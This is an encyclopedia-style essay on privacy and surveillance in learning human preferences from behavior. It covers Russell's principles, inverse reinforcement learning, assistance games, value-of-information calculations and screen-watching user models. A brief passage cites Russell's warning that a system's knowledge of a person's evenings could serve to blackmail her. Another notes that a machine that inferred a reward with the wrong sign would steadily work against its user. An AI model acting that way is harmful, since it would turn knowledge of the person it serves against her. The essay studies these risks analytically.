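# Privacy and surveillance in learning human preferences from behavior

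## Learning what people want from what they do

In artificial intelligence, preference learning means estimating what a person wants from evidence, chiefly the person's behavior. A machine that does this, called a preference learner, does not need its user to write out every goal beforehand. Interest in such machines comes largely from the worry that people leave things out when they write down objectives, and that a capable machine may pursue what they wrote instead of what they meant. Preference learning directly affects privacy because behavior can serve as evidence only if something observes it.

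An assistant that books flights has to find out whether its user prefers the aisle or the window. It could ask her, which researchers call a query, or it could infer her preference from what she does. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019, p. 192) illustrates the second method with a traveler called Harriet. The airline gives Harriet a window seat, and she accepts it without checking the seat map for a free aisle seat. The assistant, which began with no firm estimate of her preference, now gives more weight to the possibility that she is roughly indifferent or likes the window.

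That inference depends on more than one click. Harriet probably noticed where the seat was, and she probably wasn't in a hurry. If she had been booking from the back of a taxi, accepting the seat would reveal almost nothing about her seat preferences. The assistant already needs to know something about her day to interpret even a trivial choice correctly. The inference also relies on something she did not do, which an observer can notice only by seeing the whole booking session.

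### Russell's three principles

Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the example to support a general proposal for AI. On page 173, he sets out three principles to guide researchers and developers, not laws for machines to obey. The first is that the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as far as possible. The second is that the machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are. The third is that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior."

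Russell uses "preferences" broadly. He asks the reader to imagine two films, each showing in full detail a life the reader might lead, and to say which life is better or that neither is. Anything that could change the choice counts as a preference, however far in the future it lies. This includes seats, and by the same test it would include a camera in the kitchen, though Russell does not mention one. In his interview with Carroll, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, he gave the economists' version, in which a person can in principle rank possible futures without having a number in mind for each.

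These preferences belong to individuals. On page 178, Russell proposes a separate predictive model for each person on Earth and notes that Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles. Gardels reports in *Human-Compatible AI* that Russell cited this passage years later to rebut the charge that alignment researchers want to install one set of values in every machine. The Facebook comparison shows that it is feasible to keep user models, or stored sets of beliefs about individual people, on this scale, but it won't reassure people who dislike Facebook's profiles.

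Russell uses "behavior" just as broadly, to include hypothetical choices as well as actual ones. He doubts that a preference with no effect on any possible choice would mean anything (page 177). His list of evidence (pages 180 and 181) includes cameras, keyboards and touch screens on billions of machines that share data with one another, as well as books, films, broadcasts and Sumerian records of copper traded for barley. It also includes furniture. An alien who looked into empty houses while everyone was on holiday could learn from the carpets that people like soft floors, and from the vases that people don't want vases to fall.

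The third principle specifies a source of information, but not how much of it to collect or from whom. A machine can learn plenty about what people in general like by reading what is in a library, without watching anybody, but it can't learn Harriet's taste in seats that way.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine receives a reward signal and searches for behavior that increases the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behavior and infers the goals or rewards that would explain it. Russell traces his interest in the method to 1997, when he and his colleagues hoped to train simulated insects to move like real ones and realized they did not know what the real insects were optimizing.

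In its Bayesian form the method is a single rule of updating:

P(θ | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | θ) × P(θ)

Here θ stands for what the person wants. P(θ) is the machine's estimate of θ before it observes any behavior, and P(behavior | θ) is the probability that someone who wants θ would act as this person did. Calculating P(behavior | θ) requires a theory of how people choose. The simplest theory is that they always choose the best option. A common, less strict version gives each option a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so people make mistakes but seldom serious ones.

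Standard inverse reinforcement learning relies on passive observation, recording what a person does anyway without asking or testing. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two faults in this method. First, the robot may adopt the person's preference as its own. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. The designer can fix this easily by attaching the preference to the person. Second, the method treats people as if they acted alone, but making coffee efficiently in front of a robot is a poor way to teach it. A person who wanted help would explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are, and a good robot would ask about the button with the steam symbol. A learner that treats these exchanges as ordinary coffee-making will misinterpret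 them.

### The assistance game

They instead proposed a two-player game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and Russell now calls an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same payoff, which depends on a parameter, again written θ, that only the human knows.

The formal definition consists of a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of the next state, a set of possible values of θ, a reward function, a starting distribution, and a discount factor for later rewards. The reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), assigns a number to each combination of state, human action, robot action and θ. The opening state and θ are drawn at random from the starting distribution, and only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions. Both then receive the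 same reward, and each sees the other's action. In the flight case, θ would represent how much more Harriet values an aisle seat than a window seat, and the assistant's actions would include booking either one.

In this game, the robot's strategy may depend on the complete history of states and of both players' actions. Only θ is private, and the human has no way to conceal an action. The reward depends on the state, the two actions and θ, and the basic game includes no penalty for observation, even if the person hates being recorded or being known. A designer could add one by making "turn on the camera" one of the robot's actions and letting θ include how much the person minds.

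Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. Once the robot has updated its belief, it no longer needs the record of past behavior and could delete it. Deletion would protect privacy only to a limited extent, since the belief is itself a model of the user. The theorem also assumes a set of possible θ that the designer fixed at the start. A company that later wanted to predict meals as well as seats would have a new use for the old recordings, and so a reason to keep them.

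The person in the game has a motive to be understood, and an example from the same paper shows how that motive changes behavior. Harriet wants paperclips and staples; a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She can make two items, either two of one kind or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. On her own she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that sees two paperclips will reasonably make 90 more, for a total of 92 × 0.52, or about 47.8. If she makes one of each and the robot responds by making 50 of each, the total is 51. She gives up 0.04 of her own output and gains more than 3. Leaving discounting aside, she does better making one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

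Later work builds on this incentive. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) uses the word "cooperative" because a human who behaves informatively gets more help from the robot. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) describes a variant in which the joint payoff is the accuracy of the robot's estimate, so the person's only goal is to be read correctly. It also proves that a robot that takes behavior at face value, paired with a human who is teaching, does better than a robot that assumes it is being taught, paired with a human who is not teaching. An assistant that took Harriet's idle acceptance of a window seat for a deliberate hint would be making the worse of these two mistakes.

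All of this depends on the robot and the person sharing a payoff. The robot never uses what it learns against the person, so she has no reason to hide. Russell notes on page 181 that people have an incentive to be truthful in cooperative games and dishonest in many others. The basic model doesn't account for someone who would rather not be understood at all.

### Recording, inferring and acting

The game combines recording, inference and action, though a person might object to each separately. In the flight case, the assistant records that Harriet never opened the seat map. It infers that she probably does not care much for the aisle, and stores this in its user model. It then acts by booking the window seat on her next trip.

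An organization can record people's behavior without inferring much from it. Russell mentions an estimate that the Stasi, the East German secret police, had twenty billion pages of paper files, and observes that processing the incoming information began to exceed what any human organization could do. Much of citizens' protection came from that limit. Software that understands speech and text removes the limit, so old recordings become more revealing even if nobody records anything new.

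An assistant can also infer facts that nobody reported. In Russell's example on page 68, an assistant that reads a message about a child in the hospital can conclude that the child is not at home and that the school will need to know. Russell calls the ability to keep track of things a system does not observe directly "an essential skill". It also means that people who choose carefully what to reveal still don't control what the system will believe. The child here is a bystander, someone who appears in the record through contact with the user.

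An inference also doesn't have to lead straight to an action, and a robot can sometimes do better by asking first. Quanta Magazine describes a robot that estimates an expensive hotel room would be worth somewhere between −40 and +60 to Harriet, with an average of +10. Booking it outright yields 10 on average, and doing nothing yields 0. Asking her first yields more than 10 on average, because she turns the room down if she would have disliked it. The average is 18 if every value in the range is equally likely. Another danger is that the same belief can serve very different actions. Knowing how someone spends her evenings could help a machine schedule her calls or, as Russell warns on pages 104 and 105, blackmail her.

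In the assistance game, only actions can do harm, because only actions change the payoff. The rules let the robot observe the person, and its inferences are just calculations in its memory. People who object to being watched or profiled often object to the recording or the inference itself, before anyone acts on it.

### Russell on assistants and privacy

Russell (2016) wrote in *Your robot personal assistant will know when you're stressed, tired or hungry* that digital assistants had so far lacked context. A human assistant knows when the boss is tired and whom she would like to avoid. A digital assistant could learn such things from her messages, calendar, finances, bedroom thermostat, bathroom scale and car. Russell added that these assistants would succeed only to the extent that people trusted them with their security and privacy.

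In *Human Compatible*, Russell writes on page 68 that a system with access to email, texts, phone calls and conversations at home could form a fairly complete picture of its user's life, perhaps fuller than the one a nineteenth-century butler had of his employer's. He concedes on pages 70 and 71 that an assistant would probably be of little use if it knew nothing about its user or could not pool information from many users. But he argues that people need not give up their privacy, because learning algorithms can work on encrypted data through secure multiparty computation, which computes a joint result without revealing anyone's inputs. He says it "remains to be seen" whether companies will adopt this technique without legislation. He expects users to trust an assistant only if its primary obligation is to them and not to the company that made it.

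The encryption addresses the worry about pooling but does little for the other half of the problem, because Harriet's own assistant needs information about her to help her. When a product fails, Russell's diagnosis also tends to call for more sensing. The inhabitants of an experimental smart home in 2003 often had to sit in the dark when visitors stayed past the usual bedtime. He attributes such failures to the system's poor access to what people were doing and its inability to understand it. The cameras and microphones in what he describes as a "truly smart home" would record the visitors too.

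His chapter on the misuses of AI is much darker. He compares machine surveillance under a controlling regime to a personal Stasi operative for every citizen, and he objects to the "psychic cost" of intrusive monitoring and coercion in itself, even where everyone behaves well. Yet when he returns to observation as a source of data about preferences, on page 180, he mentions privacy only in a parenthesis, saying that the machines will share what they see "subject to privacy constraints, of course".

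The word "constraints" is awkward there because the three principles contain an objective and no constraints. If Harriet's wish to be left alone is a preference, it falls under the first principle, and the machine should weigh it with everything else she wants. If it is a constraint, the machine must respect it regardless of her other preferences, and the principles need an addition that Russell does not supply in that passage.

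Russell is similarly imprecise about how much information machines need about people's preferences. He writes on page 177 that a machine that knew nothing about human preferences would be of no use. But in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he cites work in which a robot that knows nothing about them can still help by widening the range of actions open to the person. The essay also describes preference information flowing from people to machines while the machines are running, so observation continues after the product ships. In a talk quoted by the UC San Diego Library, he says that better AI gives better outcomes because it is better at inferring preferences. That improvement might come from observing people more, or from reasoning more about fewer observations.

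How much does a preference learner have to observe before it is useful, and when does further observation stop helping? May the person refuse to be observed? If privacy is one preference among many, the learner can weigh Harriet's refusal against what she would gain from being observed, and might observe her anyway. If privacy is instead a constraint, the learner must not observe her once she refuses, even if she gets the wrong seat as a result.

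## What more observation adds and what it cannot settle

For a choice as simple as an airline seat, a preference learner gets most of the benefit of watching from the first few observations. Simple arithmetic shows this, and also shows where the benefit ends.

It relies on the model of choice in which people make mistakes but seldom serious ones. Written out in full, the model is:

P(choice | θ) = exp(β × U(choice, θ)) / Σ exp(β × U(option, θ))

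U(choice, θ) is the utility of a choice to someone who wants θ, and the sum runs over all available options. The number β sets how reliably the person picks higher-utility options. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best option. Researchers call such a chooser noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational.

This formula gives P(behavior | θ) in Bayes' rule. For several independent choices, that term is the product of their probabilities. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, apply the same rule to sequences of actions, replacing each action's immediate utility with its long-run value.

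Economists arrived at the choice formula separately and interpret its randomness differently. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that in the economists' version, the person always picks her best option, but for reasons an outsider can only partly see. Much of the machine-learning work instead models the chooser as directly preferring some randomness. The difference matters for privacy because seeing more of Harriet's day would make her odd choices easier to interpret if they come from circumstances the assistant can't see, such as the taxi or a sore back, but not if they come from carelessness.

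### The aisle or the window

Suppose the assistant starts with even odds on whether Harriet prefers the aisle or the window. She picks the seat she prefers 80% of the time, and a right booking is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0. (In the formula, β is then ln 4, about 1.39.) Each booking the assistant observes multiplies the odds that she prefers the seat she took by four, so it does best by booking whichever seat she has taken more often.

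With no observations, it is right half the time. With one, it is right 80% of the time. With three, it is right whenever at least two of them match her preference, which has probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Bookings observed | Expected payoff | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | – |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.096 |
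| 5 | 0.942 | 0.046 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.025 |
| 9 | 0.980 | 0.014 |

The gains in the right-hand column are values of information. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from having one more piece of evidence:

VOI = Σ P(e) × max E[U(action) | e] − max E[U(action)]

The value of the evidence e is the average payoff of the best action after seeing e, taken over everything e might turn out to be, minus the payoff of the best action without the evidence. If gathering the evidence doesn't itself reduce the payoff and the learner's model is right, this value is never negative, because the learner can always ignore what it sees. It is zero when no possible finding would change the decision.

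This is why the table skips the even numbers. A second booking by itself leaves the average payoff at exactly 0.80. If it matches the first, the assistant books the seat it would have booked anyway. If it doesn't, the assistant faces a tie and might as well choose at random.

The payoff cannot exceed 1, so after seven bookings even perfect knowledge of Harriet's taste would add only 0.033. Observing nine bookings instead of seven gets her the right seat on between one and two more flights in a hundred.

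The assistant could instead ask her. If she answers truthfully 98% of the time, the payoff is 0.98, as good as nine observations. Three bookings in a row for the same seat are stronger evidence than her answer, giving odds of 64 to 1 rather than 49 to 1, but three bookings all agree only about half the time. The payoff from watching a fixed number of bookings is an average that includes the cases where they disagree.

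The assistant could also watch until one seat leads by three bookings and then stop. It would be right 64 times in 65, after slightly fewer than five bookings on average. A designer can therefore avoid nearly half the recording, with no loss of accuracy, by letting the assistant stop when it is sure enough.

Two changes to the example have opposite implications for broader observation. In the first, the assistant sees enough of Harriet's day to know when she was rushed, so it reads each booking correctly 95% of the time. One booking now reveals her preference more reliably than five did before. This is a good argument for broader observation, but it means the assistant sees her calendar and messages as well as her seat choices.

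The other change is to drop the assumption that her slips are independent. Suppose that one traveler in ten books seats for a lasting reason unrelated to her own taste, such as a husband who always wants the window. For that traveler, inferring taste from even an endless record is no better than a coin toss, so the assistant's average accuracy across all travelers can't rise above 0.95 however long it watches. Asking one question still gives 0.98. Past a certain point, the assistant needs a different kind of evidence rather than more bookings.

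### Many wants behind one habit

The traveler with the husband is a mild case of a problem that researchers found early in work on inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of rewards under which a given pattern of behavior is optimal, and found that the set is large. It includes some silly rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behavior optimal because nothing matters to the person. To choose among the rewards, Ng and Russell preferred those under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin. They offered this as a heuristic, and it adds an assumption that the behavior does not supply.

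Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Adding the same constant to every reward, or doubling them all, doesn't change how Harriet ranks her options. Other ambiguities matter when circumstances change. Suppose she always takes the window seat. She may like the view or want a wall to sleep against, and on most aircraft either preference leads to the same seat. In a row where the window seat has a wall but no window, the two preferences lead to different choices. Forty more bookings on ordinary aircraft would not help the assistant predict which seat she would choose in that row.

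Rawat and Rust illustrate the problem by counting unknowns. If a person faces ten situations with two options in each, ten numbers fully describe her behavior, one probability per situation. By their count, a full account of what lies behind that behavior has 211 unknowns, which cover her rewards, her beliefs about what leads to what, and how much she discounts the future. They also construct a reward that always fits perfectly, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often she takes it, but this only restates her behavior.

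Their survey describes one systematic way to change a reward without changing the person's best behavior, as long as the same actions lead to the same results. The changed reward adds a bonus when she enters certain situations and subtracts it, suitably discounted, when she leaves. If her actions start to have different results, a machine that learned the changed reward may predict the wrong behavior.

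None of this matters much for an assistant whose only job is to do what its user would have done in familiar settings. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a machine can perform nearly as well as the expert it watched, measured by the expert's own reward function, even if it never recovers that function. An assistant can book good seats for years without having learned why Harriet likes them. Her reasons become important when it has to make a choice it has never observed her make.

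### Preferences and mistakes

Ng and Russell assumed that the person acts optimally. If she doesn't, a worse problem arises, and even complete surveillance doesn't solve it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward, meaning what she wants, and a planner, meaning the process, wise or foolish, that turns her wants into actions. The machine observes only the actions. To make the case as favorable as possible, they assume it can already predict perfectly what she would do in every situation she could meet, so further observation would add nothing.

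Even so, any reward at all is compatible with what it knows. The proof takes a line. Pick any reward you like, and pair it with a planner that produces this behavior whatever the reward is. For Harriet and her window seats, the compatible pairs include:

- a Harriet who wants nothing and books window seats out of blind habit
- a Harriet whose sole desire is to do precisely what she does
- a Harriet who hates window seats and is perfectly, reliably bad at getting what she wants.

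Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine can't rule out these absurd accounts by preferring the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward. Any sensible account of Harriet already contains her behavior, because running the planner on the reward generates it. A few more symbols are enough to build one of the absurd accounts from that behavior, so the absurd account can't be much longer than the sensible one. The account in which Harriet hates what she chooses is also about as short, because it only adds a minus sign in front of the reward and another in front of the planner.

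The proof applies only to "reasonable" programming languages, because program length depends on the language and someone could rig one to make the true account the shortest. The further claim that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. But the minus-sign argument doesn't need that conjecture, and the problem it identifies is serious by itself, since a machine that got the sign wrong would steadily work against its user.

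In practice, designers get around this problem by assuming something about the planner, most often the noisy rationality of the seat example. If that assumption is wrong, more data can make the error worse. Suppose Harriet intends to be asleep by eleven, but on 25 nights out of 30 she is still looking at her phone at one. An assistant that assumes she does what she prefers 80% of the time multiplies the odds that she prefers the phone by four for every late night and divides them by four for every early one. After a week it would still have some doubt, but after a month it would put the odds at about a trillion to one that she prefers the phone.

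Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's wants and weaknesses all the time, and often agree. Observation alone can't support those judgments, so people must share what the paper calls "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as a sensible way to pursue it. A machine needs such assumptions too, and someone has to choose them. The choice isn't neutral, because American and Indian respondents in research the paper cites explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, given a few good assumptions, the rest can be learned from data.

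Asking Harriet does not fully solve the problem, because her answer is also behavior, and the 98% in the seat example is an assumption about how her words relate to her wants. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of the questions can change what people report about their values. Still, it is much safer to assume that she usually means what she says about seats than that whatever she does at one in the morning is what she wants.

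### Choosing the tests

A learner that can arrange the choices it observes does far better than one that observes whatever choices happen to arise. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a machine that acts for the same person in a series of tasks. They split the person's reward in each task into a known part specific to that task, such as arriving before a meeting, and an unknown part, θ, that stays the same across tasks, such as her concern for comfort, money or good manners. The machine's aim is to learn θ.

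The machine can never find θ from a single task, for the reasons Ng and Russell gave. But if it can design the tasks, it can use a binary search to find θ to within an error of ε after a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε). The machine offers the person a choice between staying in some situation and leaving for a neutral one, and attaches a bonus or penalty to staying. Her decision shows whether the situation is worth more or less to her than the amount attached. The machine then moves the amount to the middle of the remaining range and offers the choice again.

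For example, suppose an assistant knows only that an aisle seat is worth between $100 less and $100 more to Harriet than a window seat. It shows her both at the same price and she takes the aisle, so the difference is between $0 and $100. Next it shows her the aisle at $50 extra. Ten such choices, each halving the range, narrow it to about 20 cents. If the assistant could only watch her buy tickets at the airline's usual prices, with both seats costing the same, it could learn which seat she prefers but not by how much, even after a thousand purchases.

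The theorem assumes easier conditions than a machine would face in practice. Each demonstration shows the person's choice in every situation at once, while a real person makes one choice at a time, so a real search takes longer the more things there are to learn about. The theorem also assumes that she always chooses correctly. One careless click would send the search into the wrong half of the range, so a practical version would have to repeat its offers. Because the theorem assumes she makes no mistakes, it doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating a person's mistakes from her preferences.

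Amin and colleagues also consider a machine with no say over the tasks. It proposes what to do in each one, and the person steps in with a demonstration only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. They prove that the machine will need correcting at most

2d(d + 1) × log(4√d / ε)

times, which is of order d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of separate features that make up the person's reward. With ten features and a tolerance of 0.1, the ceiling is about 1,065 corrections. With twenty features it is about 4,360. These are guarantees against the most awkward sequence of tasks imaginable, and ordinary life should be gentler. But some such growth is unavoidable: for any learning method there is a sequence of tasks that forces a number of mistakes of order d log(1/ε).

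The bound limits the number of corrections, not the hours of observation, and the person demonstrates nothing while the machine is doing well. This is much less intrusive than continuous recording, though somebody has to notice the errors. The bound also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever identify θ. If the tasks keep repeating, the machine can be right every time by copying the last demonstration, and it will learn nothing more about the person.

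Here too, the variety of observations matters more than their volume. If all of a person's options are equal in some respect, her choices reveal nothing about how much she cares about it. Rawat and Rust report in their survey a similar 2021 result by Cao and colleagues, that a learner can identify a reward, up to a constant, by observing the same person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. Even an unlimited record from one environment would not be enough. Arranging the two environments means experimenting on the person, and she may object to that more than to being watched.

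### Watching someone who is still learning

All of this assumes that Harriet knows what she likes, and often she doesn't yet. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) describes a film service whose user tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The service can observe which films she watches, but only she knows how much she enjoyed each one.

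They first assume only that she learns with "no regret", meaning that her average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks toward zero over time. The service can then do well by assuming that her latest choice is her favorite. If the best film is worth at most 1 more than the worst, the service's total loss is at most 1 more than her own total loss while learning.

Beyond a user's favorite, observation provably guarantees nothing about her preferences. A user who watches a thriller every night from the first evening may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or she may like all genres equally and never have had a reason to switch. Both kinds of user have no regret and leave the same record. A service that estimates how much each likes comedies will be wrong about at least one of them by a fixed amount every night, for as long as it watches.

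An observer can learn more if she makes Boltzmann-noisy choices based on estimates that gradually approach her true tastes, because her occasional comedies are then informative. If she ends up watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, the differences between the logarithms of those shares give the gaps between her tastes. With β = 1, thrillers are ahead of comedies by about 0.69 and comedies are ahead of documentaries by about 1.10. Abdel Sadek and colleagues bound the error of this method. If the user learns at a typical rate, the average error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of choices observed, so halving it takes about four times as many choices.

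The bound applies only once the person has tried every option at least once, and it weakens in proportion to how rarely she picks the least popular option. The service needs about a hundred times as many observations to get the same guarantee when that option has a 1% share instead of a 10% share. The service also has to know β, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that the Boltzmann model doesn't capture the ways in which human reasoning is limited.

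Giles and Chan had found earlier, in simulations, that a person who is still learning can reveal more about her preferences than one who has finished learning. In their smallest example, someone presses one of two buttons to get an apple or a banana. If the buttons work at random, an experienced user has no reason to favor either, and her presses reveal nothing. A beginner doesn't know the buttons are random, so whether she changes buttons after seeing a result is evidence of what she wanted. If she gets an apple and presses the same button again, she probably likes apples; if she switches, she probably wanted the banana.

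The advantage disappears if the machine is wrong about whether the person is still learning. In a small grid world with 25 candidate rewards, the machine began by giving each a 4% probability. After 181 demonstrations by a learner it modeled as an expert, its probability for the true reward had barely changed. It did about as badly when it modeled an expert as a learner. When its model allowed for learning but had the details wrong, it usually did well. These are toy simulations with no human subjects, and when the choosers were more reliable, the expert was more informative than the learner. Still, the results suggest that modeling a person correctly can help more than collecting many extra recordings of her.

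### How much data real systems use

In the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of, Barnes and colleagues (2024) estimated what travelers want from a route using 110 million trips recorded by Google Maps and a model with 360 million parameters. The route recommendations improved by 16 to 24%. However, the trips came from many people and were used to estimate how travelers in general weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, so no individual needs to contribute millions of trips to be well served by the model.

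A field experiment on Alibaba, the Chinese shopping platform, is better evidence on the value of data about the particular customer. In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) randomly selected more than half a million customers and stopped the homepage's recommendation algorithm from using their personal data. Recommendations became concentrated on a narrower range of products. Clicks, browsing and sales all dropped sharply compared with customers whose data the algorithm still used, and niche sellers suffered disproportionately.

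That is strong evidence that personal data matters for recommendation, and anyone who argues that assistants need almost none must account for it. But the experiment compared a great deal of personal data with none, which in the seat example corresponds to the increase from 0.50 to 0.98, most of which comes from the first booking. It doesn't show how many of a customer's past clicks the algorithm needed, or whether a short list of questions would have recovered most of the loss. Clicks and sales are also the platform's measures of success, and a customer who buys less because the homepage tempts her less is not necessarily worse off.

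Work on language models suggests that the first few observations add the most there too. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that people's tastes in answers vary along a small number of dimensions. They learn a set of base rewards from many users and describe each new user as a weighted mixture of them, so they only have to estimate that user's weights. About ten responses from the user were enough. In tests, real people preferred the personalized answers to the default answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 67% of comparisons.

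In Amin and colleagues' terms, the method makes d small. A learner that knows how people's tastes are related doesn't have to learn each of Harriet's separately. But the base rewards come from other people's answers, so the method needs little data from each new user only because it has already collected more from earlier ones. It cannot learn a taste that no mixture of the base rewards can express, however many responses the user gives. A 67% win rate over a generic answer also falls short of knowing somebody well.

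The Alibaba and language-model results are more consistent than they first appear. Having some information about a person is much more useful than having none, and a small amount of the right information can help a lot. Neither study measured how much an assistant gains from its thousandth hour of observing the same person, which one would want to know before recommending continuous recording.

A learner can sometimes infer preferences without observing behavior at all. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turned the idea behind Russell's empty houses into an algorithm. A robot enters a room where somebody has been living and infers what that person wanted by simulating the possible pasts that could have led to the room's present state. If a vase stands intact in the middle of the floor, people have presumably been taking the trouble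 to walk around it, so the robot should as well. The method can pick up preferences so obvious that nobody would think to mention them, but only if they leave a trace. A living room holds no evidence of whether its owner prefers aisle seats. The method can also intrude on privacy, since a robot can learn a good deal about someone from her bedroom while she is away.

### Common choices, rare choices and unvoiced needs

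An assistant clearly does not need to watch its user all the time to learn her common preferences. Choices about seats, coffee and the route to work recur often, mistakes do little harm, and a handful of observations or one question reveals nearly all the assistant could learn. A long record can even delay it in recognizing a change. If Harriet hurts her knee and starts to need the aisle, an assistant that has recorded eight window bookings and one aisle booking, and weighs them all equally, will need seven more aisle bookings in a row just to become undecided, though she could tell it about the knee in a sentence.

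Rare choices, such as which surgeon to see or whether to move closer to an aging parent, are harder to learn about from observation. The assistant may never have seen Harriet make the choice, and more hours of recording mostly capture routine choices such as what she eats for breakfast. What it has learned from her other choices helps only to the extent that the same features matter in both. Her willingness to pay for comfort on flights, for example, may or may not carry over to hospitals. But the higher stakes also make asking her more worthwhile. In the seat example, one question raised the payoff by 0.48. If the right decision were worth a thousand times as much as the right seat, the same question would raise the payoff by 480, and Harriet would probably put up with a long conversation. Her answers may be less reliable than they are about seats, because she hasn't faced the decision before.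 In that case, the experience of other people who have faced it is likely to help her more than further recordings of her own life.

The best case for pervasive observation is that it can reveal needs a person never voices. An assistant can ask a useful question only if it already suspects something. If its possible values of θ cover only "aisle" and "window", it will never ask whether Harriet is afraid of flying. It might consider that possibility if it also saw that she sleeps badly before each trip and reads about air accidents at night. Passive observation can therefore turn up possibilities that neither of them would have listed. The seat arithmetic doesn't apply here, because it assumed a complete list. Some unvoiced needs matter more than the choice of seat, especially those that a person hides out of embarrassment or hasn't noticed.

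But observation can only give the assistant a suspicion. Harriet may have stopped calling her sister because they quarreled, because she is depressed, or because she keeps forgetting. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that recordings alone, however many, cannot separate what she wants from what she is failing to do. To find out, the assistant has to ask her or rely on somebody's assumptions about people like her. It could also start with an open question, such as whether anything about traveling bothers her, which takes a few seconds and records only what she chooses to say. Such a question would reveal some unvoiced needs, but not all of them.

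So an assistant meant to catch every need its user might have would require nearly constant observation, and would still be unsure what much of it meant. An assistant that handles everyday choices well and asks about the large ones needs far less. The first assistant's main advantage is that it could catch needs Harriet would never mention, even in answer to a good open question. Whether that justifies the recording depends partly on how much being watched harms or bothers her, and the seat example assumed it did neither.

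## Assistants that watch a user's screen continuously

Two research groups have built assistants that watch a user's screen throughout the day, partly to catch needs the user would never mention. Their tests are small but give some idea of what an assistant gains from that much observation.

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a general user model, a collection of plain-English statements about one person, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system may store the statement that a friend has invited the user to a wedding, with a confidence of 1. It may add that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, with a confidence of 0.4. Of the two statements, an assistant can act only on the second, which the system guessed from the invitation.

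### How screenshots become statements

The system takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, uses a few screenshots to describe in writing what was on the screen and what the user did. A privacy filter then removes anything the user would not expect the system to keep.

A language model reads the remaining text and writes out its reasoning, then a statement about the user, then a confidence score from 1 to 10, which the system rescales. It also gives each statement its own rate of decay, since "is eating ice cream" goes out of date faster than "is a PhD student".

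Next, the system searches its stored statements for related ones, favoring recent and varied results, and a language model sorts these into identical, similar and unrelated. When a new statement is similar to an old one, the model rewrites them together. In one example, the old statement is that the user periodically looks at ice cream recipes while writing, and the new one is that the user sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. Each has a confidence of 6 out of 10. The revised statement is that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user, with a confidence of 10.

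That revision pools the evidence but also adds an assumption. "Distract" implies that the user wants to be writing and that the recipes get in the way, but the same record fits someone who would rather be making ice cream. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behavior alone can't settle which is true, so the assumption must come from the language model, which raises the confidence to the maximum in the same step. If later evidence lowers a statement's confidence to zero, the system keeps the statement but by default leaves it out of search results. The user can edit or delete any statement.

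### Testing the statements

In the main test, 18 people gave the system their last 200 emails, and each judged 30 of the resulting statements. Ten came from the full system and ten from each of two cut-down versions, one without the search step and one without search or revision. The participants judged 76% of the full system's statements correct, including every one with the highest confidence. The cut-down versions did about as well, at 73% and 74%, although participants preferred the full system's statements in side-by-side comparisons.

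The full system had a clearer advantage in calibration, meaning how well its confidence matched how often it was right. Shaikh and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the system's confidence in a statement and the truth (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, against 0.36 without the search step.

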